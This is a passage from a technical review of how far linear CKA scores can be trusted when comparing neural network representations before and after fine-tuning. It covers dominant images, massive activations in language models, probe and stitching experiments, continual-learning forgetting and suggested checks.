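An earlier workshop version of the paper had the blunter title *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*. In the final version, Davari and colleagues write that they don't intend to cast doubt on linear CKA, and that some of the problematic changes are "not necessarily encountered in many applications". They made all but one of the subset translations by hand; the other appeared when they trained a network to produce chosen CKA scores. These examples don't show whether ordinary training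 has similar effects.

### Images that dominate a layer

In very wide or very deep image classifiers, long runs of consecutive layers often have nearly identical representations according to linear CKA, a pattern known as block structure. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this pattern to a small number of images.

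Inside a block, the first principal component explains most of the variance. As its share approaches 1, CKA approaches the squared correlation between the first components of the two layers. Nguyen and colleagues found that most test images lay close to zero along this component, but a few lay orders of magnitude further out than the median.

Within each network, these dominant images looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164, a 164-layer image classifier, and white backgrounds in another ResNet-164 trained from a different seed. In the first network, plain blue images produced even larger activations than the photographs had, but plain white images did not.

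Removing the 10% most dominant images from the test set eliminated the blocks in all three ResNet-164 networks examined. In one of them, removing 1% was enough. The scores already used an unbiased estimate of HSIC, so debiasing does not protect against dominant inputs. Every kernel tested was sensitive to these images, although the linear kernel produced particularly strong blocks.

Dominant images can also make a network look very different from its earlier checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 for 300 epochs (passes through the training data). The pattern of similarity among its layers hardly changed after epoch 20. But the layers had low CKA with their final versions for much of the first half of training, while the dominant images kept changing.

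In a ResNet-164, one image that dominated at the end of training had small activations before training, and its activations dropped again at epochs 120 and 240. At those points, the network's CKA with its final version was also low. A researcher who used epoch 240 as the baseline would therefore have measured a large change over the last 60 epochs, but much of that change may have come from a few images with unusual backgrounds.

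Dominant images reflect a real difference in how these networks respond to background colour, but that difference seems to have little to do with how well the networks classify. Adding a penalty for any first component with more than 20% of the variance removed the blocks, and accuracy held steady or rose slightly. ResNet-164's accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 94.4% to 94.5%.

Fine-tuned image models may be less prone to the problem. Starting from a pretrained network weakened the blocks and made networks from different seeds more alike, although the largest network still had visible blocks. Nguyen and colleagues mainly studied large networks trained on small datasets, and left language models to future work.

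### Very large activations in language models

Transformers produce outliers called massive activations, in which a few features take values thousands of times larger than normal, mostly on special tokens such as the one that marks the beginning of a text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured them in six language models working through school mathematics problems. The norm of the beginning-of-text token jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers, and fell back towards the norms of other tokens only near the end of the network. In each model, the jump happened at the same layer whatever the text.

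They prove that one such token is enough to give a text's activations a dominant direction. If M is the squared norm of that token and N is the sum of the squared norms of all the other tokens, the largest direction accounts for at least M / (M + N) of the total sum of squares. When they removed the part of LLaMA3 8B that produces the jump, the dominant direction disappeared.

Their theorem is about uncentered activations, but CKA centers them first. Whether centering removes the outlier depends on which tokens make up the rows of the matrix. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's activations become highly consistent across inputs after they suddenly grow. Centering would therefore remove most of the outlier from a matrix containing only the first token of each text. A matrix of last tokens does not contain the outlier if each text has more than one token.

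Giving each token its own row is riskier. Suppose every text has 100 tokens and the first token's norm is 100 times that of the others. First tokens make up 1% of the rows, but the difference between them and the rest accounts for 99% of the variance. If fine-tuning kept that difference and replaced everything else, CKA would still be above 0.999. If it only shrank the first tokens to the same norm as the others, without changing their direction, CKA would be about 0.07, assuming an R of 50 afterwards.

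Averaging over tokens doesn't necessarily remove the effect of an outlier token. If all the texts have the same length, the outlier adds the same amount to every average, and centering removes it. But real texts vary in length. A first token with 1,000 times the usual norm adds 20 times the usual norm to the average of a 50-token review, and only 5 times to that of a 200-token review. The largest component of the averages would then reflect review length, and two models could score close to 1 because the averages in both vary with length.

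A single token can dominate averaged activations. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, during debugging, the averaged activations of nearly any two words, including random pairs, had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1. An early token was responsible, so the study left out the first position. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) includes a correction for the same reason. An earlier version had included the tokens that mark the start or end of a sequence, and excluding them raised the estimated number of effective dimensions.

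#### Direct evidence from CKA

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on CKA itself in *LastOPD*. They compared a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the larger Qwen3-4B before training the small model to imitate the large one. CKA between their middle layers reached 0.99, although the small model scored 24.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems and the large one scored 82.9%.

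Each model had a few features far larger than the rest. The largest was 47 times the median feature in the small model and 57 times in the large one, averaged over all layers and tokens. Yang and colleagues removed the largest 1% of features from each model (20 of 2,048 and 25 of 2,560) and recalculated CKA. Before the removal, nearly all pairs of middle layers looked equally similar, and many of the small model's layers were most similar to the same few layers of the large one. Afterwards, the best matches moved closer to layers at the same relative depth, and CKA between the two last layers was only 0.38.

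These two models differ in size and ability, so neither is a baseline for the other. Fine-tuning, however, starts from a model that already has massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked Pythia models through pretraining and found that these activations appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and persisted to the end. If fine-tuning also preserves them, they will usually raise CKA scores and hide other changes.

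This suggests another explanation for the scores from the largest OLMo2 model, which stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64 and then fell to 0.94. The middle layers may have scored higher because a shared outlier hid changes there, not because fine-tuning affected them less. In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, the norms of different tokens become similar again in roughly the last 15% of layers, and layer 56 is at a similar depth, 88% of the way through the model. This explanation is only a conjecture, but recalculating the scores without the first token would test it.

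An outlier can also differ between closely related models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examines versions of GPT-2 Medium without layer normalisation, the step that rescales activations inside each layer. The first token's norm grows from about 500 to 3,600 in the ordinary model, but stays between about 300 and 500 in the version without layer normalisation. This difference alone could sharply lower a CKA score that includes first tokens.

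#### Removing the outliers

Some researchers now routinely remove the largest features before calculating CKA. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026, *How Perturbations Propagate*) used CKA to measure how typing errors and scrambled words affect GPT-2's activations. They ranked the features by their variance on clean text and dropped the top five from both the clean and corrupted activations before calculating the score.

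Removing the features that are dominant in the baseline has two drawbacks for a study of fine-tuning. A feature that becomes dominant only after fine-tuning stays in the matrix. The score also stops being invariant to rotation, because a rotation can spread one large feature across many columns. Removing principal components instead preserves this invariance, but a removed component can contain most of what the layer encodes.

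The largest features are often important to the model as well. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that setting them to zero greatly reduced the accuracy of most language models, while zeroing the same number of random features made almost no difference. The large features helped the models predict common words. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues left the largest features out of their training objective for matching the two models' layers, the small model scored 5.6% on the mathematics problems, compared with 11.3% when they kept them in. A researcher who reports only a score computed without the largest features could therefore miss a change in the features that matter most to the output.

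### Losing information without a fall

The same weighting can also hide a serious loss of information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last layer of BERT, an early language model with 768 features per layer, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they compared what was left with the original layer. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models pretrained from different seeds.

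To find out how much the deletions mattered, they trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. A probe trained on the whole layer classified 80% of reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They tested CKA alongside the orthogonal Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of CCA that weights patterns by how much they contribute to the layer's activations.

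| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not show more change than a new random seed would cause until only about 23 of the 768 components remained. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

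The three measures fall in this order because they weight components differently. After components are deleted, CKA equals the square root of the share of squared variance that remains. For two representations scaled to norm 1, the squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2p, where p is a similarity between 0 and 1. After the same deletion, p equals the square root of the share of unsquared variance that remains. PWCCA weights each component roughly by its standard deviation, and plain CCA ignores variance.

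Suppose a layer has 768 components, where the second has half the variance of the first, the third has a third of the variance of the first, and so on. Deleting the 97% of components with the smallest variances removes 48% of the total variance.

| Measure | What a component's weight depends on | Similarity after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | variance squared | 0.99 |
| Procrustes (p) | variance | 0.72 |
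| PWCCA, with weights from the full layer | roughly the standard deviation | about 0.15 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | nothing, all count equally | 0.03 |

The BERT test is limited as evidence about fine-tuning because training doesn't normally delete components in order of size. Its threshold for detecting a loss, the difference between pretraining seeds, is also high. Two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model usually differ much less, so CKA might detect the loss sooner if the difference between such runs were the threshold. But the probe results do show that small components can carry information while barely affecting CKA.

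#### Why not give small components more weight?

Because PWCCA is sensitive to small components, differences between seeds can outweigh differences in depth. Ding and colleagues compared every layer of one pretrained BERT with every layer of another that differed only in its seed, and averaged the results over five such pairs. Layer 7 of one model had a larger PWCCA distance from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network, including the first and the last.

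CKA did better on this test, scoring the two copies of layer 7 as more similar to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own model. The Procrustes distance made this distinction only for layers four or five apart. It ranked between the other two measures on both tests, and Ding and colleagues also found that it did consistently well in a larger set of benchmarks.

The Procrustes distance is also less sensitive to outliers. When one input in 10,000 moves 59 times the typical distance, CKA falls to 0.5, but p falls only to about 0.86. A more distant outlier can still lower p greatly, because p approaches √b (0.01 in this example) as the distance grows. The outlier would hardly change CCA, but CCA would give a component of pure noise as much weight as the layer's main feature.

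#### Small changes in the activations

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, prove a bound that makes the lack of sensitivity more precise. If training or anything else changes the centered activations from X to X + E, and E is small, then 1 − CKA is at most about

2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖

The fall in CKA depends on the square of the change. Because ‖XᵀX‖ equals ‖X‖² / √R, a 5% change in the activations lowers the score by at most about 0.005√R. When R is 25, CKA stays at about 0.975 or higher, regardless of how the change affects the model's output.

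Usama and Chang used CKA to study system prompts, the instructions that developers place before a user's message. They compared the activations of 17 language models with and without such a prompt, and counted a layer as modified if its CKA score was below 0.95. Across the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona modified 50.3% of layers on average. Safety instructions modified 7.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from near-empty prompts. Linear probes could still classify the type of prompt at every layer. Usama and Chang conclude that the models reliably register safety instructions but don't deeply act on them.

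Across the models, the share of modified layers had a rank correlation of 0.761 with the change in responses. Even so, the low figure for safety instructions has another possible explanation. If a safety prompt shifted the activations of every token in a user's message by the same vector, centering would remove the shift and CKA would stay at 1. A probe could still detect the prompt from the shift, and the shift could still affect, through later layers, whether the model refuses.

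## Whether a fall tracks lost information or changed computation

The fourth premise in a claim of reorganisation is that the change in geometry altered what a layer encodes or what the network does with it. CKA can't test this, so the evidence has to come from studies that compare CKA scores with another measure, such as the accuracy of a linear probe or of a network with some of its layers swapped out. The most detailed comparison uses image classifiers that learn one task after another.

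### Forgetting in image classifiers

A network that learns a second task often does much worse on the first one afterwards, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used CKA to find which layers were responsible. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each. In the main version, a network first learned to classify aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The tasks shared the body of the network, but each had its own output layer.

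Ramasesh and colleagues compared each block of layers before and after training on the second task. CKA stayed close to 1 in the lower layers, near the input, and fell steeply in the higher ones. They found the same pattern in three standard designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and concluded that the higher layers are the main source of forgetting.

Researchers who trained a network on two tasks in sequence ran two experiments in addition to measuring CKA. In the first, they froze the lowest layers before training on the second task. The network still learned that task about as well, so it hadn't needed to change those layers. In the second, they took the network after both tasks and reset some layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest layers restored much more of the lost accuracy on the first task than resetting the lowest ones, which is direct evidence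 that weight changes in the higher layers caused the drop. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) similarly describes CKA as a way to compare representations and layer freezing as a way to establish which layers cause an effect.

However, accuracy can drop without a loss of information. The output layer for the first task wasn't trained further while the body of the network changed, so the network could fail on that task even if its higher layers still separated the five classes.

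Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, using the same models and training procedure. They fitted a linear probe to each block on the first task's images, then fitted a new one after the network had learned the second task. The ResNet's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%, but that of a probe on its last block fell by only 5.7 percentage points. Roughly three quarters of the forgetting therefore came from a mismatch between the new activations and the old output layer, which refitting that layer would repair.

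The table sets their probe results beside the CKA scores, which they took from Ramasesh and colleagues and didn't measure again.

| ResNet block | Linear CKA | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearest the input) | 0.97 | 63.5% | 64.6% | +1.1 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 71.6% | 71.3% | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 77.6% | 76.5% | −1.1 |
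| 4 | 0.31 | 80.1% | 79.0% | −1.1 |
| 5 (nearest the output) | 0.22 | 85.8% | 80.1% | −5.7 |

CKA ranks the blocks well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between CKA and the probe's loss, and the block with the lowest CKA lost the most. But the size of a fall in CKA poorly predicts the size of the loss. CKA falls from 0.78 to 0.31 between blocks 3 and 4 while the probe's loss stays the same, then falls by only another 0.09 at block 5, where the loss grows fivefold. Converting the scores into the smallest possible mismatch between Gram matrices doesn't help, since that gives 0.63, 0.95 and 0.98 for the last three blocks.

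CKA is an even less reliable guide to lost information when comparing different networks. Block 3 of the VGG network had a CKA of 0.66, and its probe lost 6.1 points, slightly more than the probe for the ResNet block with a CKA of 0.22.

In the two lowest ResNet blocks, training on the second task slightly improved the probe's accuracy on the first task. *Probing Representation Forgetting* criticises CKA because the score falls below 1 whether a layer becomes more or less useful for the first task.

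The probe is also narrower than CKA. It depends only on whether straight boundaries can separate the five classes, while CKA depends on all the large differences among the images, including differences in background or pose that have nothing to do with those classes. The probe's small loss shows that block 4 kept what the first task requires, but the block might have lost a lot of other information about the images.

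An appendix by Ramasesh and colleagues supports the same conclusion as the probes. After each network had forgotten the first task, they trained a linear classifier on activations from several of its stages.

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy before forgetting | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Network's accuracy after forgetting | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| New linear classifier, after forgetting | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
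| Linear classifier on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The new classifier nearly closed the gap in two of the three designs. It could draw on several stages at once, and it relied more on the earlier ones after forgetting. The networks as a whole had therefore kept most of the information, but this experiment can't show how much of it remained near the output. The separate probes on each block measure this for the ResNet.

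Training on a longer sequence of tasks can destroy more information. In another experiment in *Probing Representation Forgetting*, a ResNet learned ten tasks of ten classes each. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a probe fitted after the last task scored 64.8%. A network four times as wide had nearly the same final accuracy (21.2%), but its representation was more useful for the first task, with a probe scoring 70.5%.

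### Networks trained to have chosen scores

In their study of CKA's reliability, Davari and colleagues tried to change CKA scores without changing what a network does. They began with a small classifier that had 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and calculated its CKA map, a grid of the scores between every pair of its layers. Then they trained it further to reproduce the original network's outputs while matching a different map of their choosing. The procedure gave more weight to the outputs whenever accuracy on validation images dropped by more than a set tolerance, and more weight to the map otherwise.

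Accuracy was 85.5% after researchers pushed the CKA similarity between all layers towards high values and 85.4% after they pushed it towards low values. They also altered networks so that the map of similarities between layers would match a picture, such as a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot. The resulting maps closely resembled the pictures, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. They then made the maps of ResNet-34 networks up to five times the normal width match that of a normal-width network. This removed the patterns that other researchers had associated with wide networks, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

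These maps compare layers within one network, whereas studies of fine-tuning compare one layer before and after training. The maps are therefore only indirect evidence about a fall from a baseline. The two comparisons are linked because the CKA score is the cosine of an angle between two Gram matrices, and this angle obeys the triangle inequality, so it can't exceed the sum of their angles to a third. Suppose further training raises the score between the first and last layers from 0.2 to 0.9. The angle between them shrinks from 78 to 26 degrees, so at least one of the two layers must have turned by at least half the difference, or 26 degrees, from its own starting point. Its CKA against the baseline is then at most 0.90. Even a large change to the map therefore guarantees only a modest fall from the baseline.

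The training also optimized the CKA scores directly, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do. The experiment proves that networks with the same accuracy can have different CKA maps, but not that this happens often. This possibility matters most when a researcher doesn't know how a model was made, and Davari and colleagues give openly released pretrained models as an example.

Their paper also shows that early layers can score highly even when their filters differ and their features aren't equally useful. They compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with an untrained network and with one trained on random labels, which it could only memorise. In the early layers, both networks had relatively high CKA with the normal classifier. But the three networks' filters, the small grids of weights that these layers apply to each patch of an image, were drastically different, and linear probes showed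 the difference in usefulness. This fits the earlier point that early layers can score highly just by passing on the similarities among the inputs.

### Joining two networks together

Stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher cuts two trained networks at the same depth, connects the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a small map, and trains only the map. If the combined network classifies well, the later layers can use the early layers' representation.

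Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched together pairs of image classifiers that had the same design but different random seeds. A linear map plus a shift was usually enough to connect them. Stitched ResNet-20 networks came close to the accuracy of the originals at most depths, and the worst case, stitching just after the first layer, still reached 80% of the original accuracy.

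They then tracked CKA while training the map, starting from the one that minimized the squared distance between the first network's transformed activations and the second network's activations. As the stitched network's performance improved, CKA fell between the transformed activations and the second network's own activations, which the later layers had originally been trained on.

Another of their experiments comes closer to the comparison in fine-tuning studies. They stitched a network to itself with a map that initially changed nothing, so CKA started at 1 and accuracy matched the original network's. They then trained the map to lower CKA while preserving the network's performance. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no change in accuracy. For comparison, stitched ResNets from different seeds had an average CKA of 0.92.

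By the cosine argument, a score of 0.7 means that the Gram matrix changed by at least 71% of its norm. The later layers were frozen and couldn't adjust to the change, so most of it must have been in directions that hardly affect their decisions. A fall to 0.7 therefore doesn't always mean that the network computes something different. As with the chosen maps, though, the training was designed to find such a change, and the published example comes from a single layer of a widened ResNet.

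Csiszárik and colleagues also found a likely reason for such changes. When they forced the stitching map through a bottleneck of 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, a map trained on the classification task did better than one of the same size that preserved as much variance as possible. The directions with the most variance, which dominate CKA, weren't the most useful to the later layers.

Stitching is lenient in some ways. A trained linear map can undo a rotation or a rescaling, so neither counts as a change. Success also doesn't show that two networks have learned the same features. When Csiszárik and colleagues stitched networks trained on different datasets, one of general photographs and one of celebrities' faces, accuracy sometimes fell surprisingly little. Failure doesn't prove that the networks differ, either, because training can settle on a poor map.

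### Small falls with large effects

The opposite mismatch appears in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (Kalb and Beyerer, 2022). In semantic segmentation, a network assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as "horse" or "background". Kalb and Beyerer trained a network on 15 object classes, then on five more. In the main version of the second stage, the training labels marked objects from the first 15 classes as background.

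To find where forgetting occurred, researchers fed activations from the new network's early layers into the old network's later layers and measured how well the combination segmented the original classes. Two of the training methods they tested, EWC and MAS, aim to prevent forgetting by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier classes. With these methods, joining the networks within the encoder's first 16 layers still gave about 90% of the original score, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the networks were joined in the last few layers, performance collapsed even with EWC and MAS.

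CKA showed much less change in those last layers. Kalb and Beyerer conclude that minor changes in the activations severely affected what the network could do. Csiszárik and colleagues cite a similar case from continual learning, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues saw CKA stay constant while accuracy on earlier tasks dropped drastically.

Part of the mismatch may come from the method. Kalb and Beyerer left out the trained stitching map because the activations were already similar without one. A rotation or uniform shift of the activations could therefore have ruined the combined network's performance while leaving CKA at 1. The result shows that the old later layers could no longer use the new activations, which can happen without any loss of information.

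Other results suggest that much of the information hadn't been lost. With MAS, the old network could still recognise objects from the original classes using activations from layer 17, but using those from layer 18 it labelled the same regions as background. When Kalb and Beyerer switched to a training objective that allowed for the background containing objects from the original classes, the abrupt change between the two layers disappeared. The network's score on the original classes and background, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 30.6% to 45.8%.

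They also froze the encoder and retrained the remaining layers on all the classes. After ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the overall score from 9.0% to 27.9%. The same retraining gave 54.6% for a network that had learned all the classes together. So the encoder had kept some of the usable information needed to tell old and new classes apart, but far from all of it. Some of the shortfall may reflect distinctions that the network never learned, because it never trained on labelled examples of the old and new classes together.

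### Fine-tuned language models

Three studies from 2026 compare which parts of a model changed during fine-tuning with which parts perform the task, or with how well the model performs it. Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on six datasets covering sentiment, question answering and translation. To find the components that drive performance, they used edge attribution patching, which takes a normal input and a corrupted version, such as a review with its sentiment words masked. For each connection between components, the method uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if that connection carried the signal from the corrupted input instead.

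Li and colleagues found that models retained at least 90% of their performance when only the 400 most important connections for each task were kept intact. When they put the corrupted signal through those connections, performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The important components were concentrated in a few layers, which often weren't the layers that had changed most.

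That finding is weaker evidence about CKA than it first appears, because the main comparison used changes in attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others), which CKA doesn't measure. Li and colleagues report CKA scores in an appendix, which show the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers in every model.

There is also good reason to expect the components that matter for a task to differ from those that fine-tuning changes. A pretrained model may already have most of the mechanisms it needs, and fine-tuning may leave them alone while adjusting the components around them. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning strengthened existing mechanisms without building new ones. A layer can therefore be essential without changing. The mismatch is still evidence against assuming that the layer with the lowest CKA is where the model performs the task.

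The same study gives a clearer reason not to treat a fall in CKA as a loss of information. Li and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to the activations of earlier layers, to see how early the correct answer could be read. Fine-tuning made this information about the task easier to read, mostly in the later layers, where CKA also fell most.

#### Further training on synonyms

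Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, trained Llama-3-8B further on text in which they had replaced some words with related ones, such as "coach" with "trainer". For some models they replaced only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives, and for others they replaced all three. Each model had a control trained on the same amount of text, made by repeating the original sentences. They used CKA to compare 48 models, including the controls, with the original Llama-3-8B.

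In the final layer, models in the all-words condition differed most from the original, with an average CKA of 0.743, and those in the verb condition differed least, at 0.810. The verb condition nevertheless gave the best results on later classification tasks in six of eight settings, while the all-words condition had no consistent advantage.

Further training on repeated sentences accounts for 90% to 95% of the fall in CKA from 1. The controls, which had this training but no replacements, averaged 0.796, compared with 0.786 and 0.773 for the two ways of choosing replacement words. Without the controls, a researcher might have attributed almost all of the fall to the synonyms. Differences between the controls also account for much of the gap between conditions, since those for the all-words condition scored only 0.760.

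Iyer and Shani found that models that diverged more from the original, as measured by CKA, tended to have lower loss in further training and higher perplexity, meaning worse predictions, on held-out text. The rank correlations were 0.38 in size for loss, though the wording of the appendix leaves the sign unclear, and 0.35 for perplexity. They suggest that models that move further fit their training text more closely at the expense of what transfers. Both correlations are modest, each explaining at most about 15% of the variation in rank. Differences between training texts may partly explain them, because the models trained on scientific abstracts diverged most.

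The researchers also fitted linear probes for whether a word was a noun, a verb or an adjective. After further training, these probes became slightly more accurate in the later layers, by about 1.5 points in the last one, and the controls improved almost as much. Here too, CKA was about 0.8, while the tested information increased slightly.

#### The flood-depth model

*LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* identifies layer 23 as the critical transition in how the model encodes water depth, although CKA was lowest at layer 17 (0.395). The researchers also used their analysis to fine-tune selectively, with 76% to 80% fewer trainable parameters and no loss of accuracy.

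The change at layer 17 may still be relevant, even though it comes six layers before layer 23. Earlier layers may have had to change so that layer 23 could encode depth, in which case the lowest score would reflect that preparation. Or the change may have had little to do with depth. The two locations alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they show that the lowest point on a CKA profile needn't be where the model forms the answer.

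### Faults in probes and attribution methods

A defender of CKA could reply that these studies judge it by unreliable standards. A probe can pick up information that the network itself never uses, so it may still work even if the network's computation has changed. A probe can also succeed partly because a layer has many features. In the experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues, the linear classifier on an untrained ResNet scored 42% on a five-class task, where guessing would give 20%.

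If a probe classifies new images correctly, the information must be in the layer, whether or not the network uses it. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a linear classifier can't decode. The logit lens can also miss an answer in an early layer, because the layer may encode it in a format that the output layer can't decode.

The continual-learning comparison relies on successful probes, and a probe that scores 79% on a block with a CKA of 0.31 is sound evidence that the block still separates the old classes fairly well. Using the same kind of probe before and after training also cancels some of the probe's faults. The comparison is much weaker evidence about the network's computation, because the output layer had clearly stopped working well with the same activations.

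Attribution methods can go wrong in more ways. Edge attribution patching uses a linear approximation, and its results depend on how the researcher corrupts the input. When Li and colleagues corrupted the input with other words instead of the mask, the new rankings of connections correlated with the original at only 0.71 to 0.72. The cut-off of 400 connections was also their choice. Their test with real corrupted signals confirms that the selected connections matter as a group, but exactly which layers they cluster in is less certain.

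The reply is weakest against experiments that intervene on the network and measure its output. Self-stitching shows, without a probe or an attribution score, that CKA can fall below 0.7 while accuracy holds. Resetting layers, by contrast, supported what CKA had suggested about where forgetting occurs. So CKA and a probe can disagree without either being wrong, because the geometry can change greatly while one kind of information survives.

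### When a fall does predict behaviour

Falls in CKA often accompany forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues tested EWC and replay, which mixes examples from the old task into the training for the new one. Strengthening either method reduced forgetting and raised CKA in the higher layers. They point out that stability isn't the only way to prevent forgetting, and constructed a case in which the final layer's weights changed greatly while predictions on the first task stayed constant. But the common methods they tested worked by keeping the higher layers stable.

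The strongest predictive result is for CLIP, where CKA after the first pass through the training data correlated very strongly with the zero-shot accuracy (accuracy on classes outside the fine-tuning data) that remained at the end of training. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* explains that this early measurement works because the first of six passes took place near the peak learning rate, and the median run had made 40% of its final weight change by the end of that pass.

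CKA may suit this task unusually well because CLIP classifies an image by comparing its representation with those of the possible labels, so there is no new output layer to compensate for a distorted geometry. The size of the weight change can be a much poorer guide. On a set of satellite images, training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than one of the full fine-tuning runs did, but it preserved 83.8% of zero-shot accuracy, while the full run preserved 22.3%.

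However, the correlation doesn't show that the change in geometry caused the loss. The runs differed in learning rate and in how much of the model they updated, and more aggressive training could lower both CKA and zero-shot accuracy. Among runs of similar intensity, CKA might predict the loss much less well. The loss was also largely reversible. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones raised the share of zero-shot accuracy preserved under full fine-tuning from 43.9% to 90.8%. The averaged model was slightly less accurate on the satellite images, at 94.5% compared with 97.2% for a fully fine-tuned model.

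Such a relationship may hold in one kind of training but not another, as results for a different measure of drift suggest. Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that, for a simple network, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models, a measure of how far their predicted probabilities differ. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the test on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Greater divergence was associated with more forgetting of mathematics and instruction-following after training on one dataset, but often with less after training on a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation used only six results, so chance could explain the reversal. CKA on a hidden layer calls for more caution because it is less directly related to the model's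 behaviour than KL divergence between outputs.

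## How to test a claim of reorganisation

Each of the four premises needs its own checks. Most checks require only the activations of the two models, so it makes sense to run those first. Control runs take far more compute because they repeat the training.

### Ruling out noise, drift and outliers

To test the first premise, the researcher recalculates the score as debiased CKA, using many times more inputs than the layer's participation ratio. The inputs should be held out from training, because a model may represent memorised examples differently from new ones. The researcher then compares the result with control runs that use other seeds or ordinary text.

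A control can reverse a conclusion. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) tested the idea that worked examples in a prompt harm some language models by distorting their representations. It used random text as a control to separate the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of the examples' content. Length alone accounted for 40% to 79% of the apparent shift. After the length effect was subtracted, models whose representations shifted more also gained more from the examples (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.043), which is the opposite of what the distortion idea predicts.

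For the second premise, the researcher drops the 1% of inputs with the highest norms and recalculates the score. One way to remove a principal component is to find the fine-tuned layer's largest component, take its value on each input, and regress those values out of every feature in both matrices. This removes the same content from both matrices and keeps the score invariant to rotation. Repeating this with the baseline's largest component covers the case where training has erased a strong direction. If the score rises a lot, one direction caused most of the fall. If it drops, a shared outlier was masking changes elsewhere.

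Deleting a component from only one of the matrices would be misleading, because the deletion itself lowers CKA. When Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, removed only the largest principal component from a representation, CKA with the original fell to 0.27.

### Procrustes distance and shared neighbours

The third premise concerns the kind of change, so it helps to use measures that weight the geometry differently. To calculate the orthogonal Procrustes distance d, center both matrices, divide each by its norm, and find the rotation or reflection Q that brings X closest to Y:

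d² = min ‖Y − XQ‖² = 2 − 2‖YᵀX‖∗

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the amounts by which it stretches space along its main axes. The formula comes from expanding the square. X and Y each contribute 1, and with the best Q, the products of matching entries in Y and XQ add up to the nuclear norm. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values, so CKA gives more weight to large components.

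Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores large distances altogether. Let N(i) be the k inputs nearest to input i in the baseline, and M(i) the k nearest after fine-tuning. The overlap is the average share of neighbours that stay the same:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

A common variant, Jaccard similarity, divides by the number of inputs that appear in either list instead of by k. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that, for unrelated representations, the overlap divided by k averages k / (n − 1), whatever the width of the layers. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.01. The Procrustes distance, like standard CKA, makes unrelated representations look more alike when layers are wide and inputs are few, so it needs calibrating against shuffled inputs.

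Both measures also need the control runs. In a dense set of inputs, many points lie at nearly the same distance, so a small movement can swap one neighbour for another.

### Predicting each representation from the other

Neither measure shows whether the old features are still there. To check this, the researcher fits two linear regressions, one predicting the new features from the baseline features and the other doing the reverse. The researcher has to test both on held-out inputs, because a regression with more features than inputs can fit even unrelated data.

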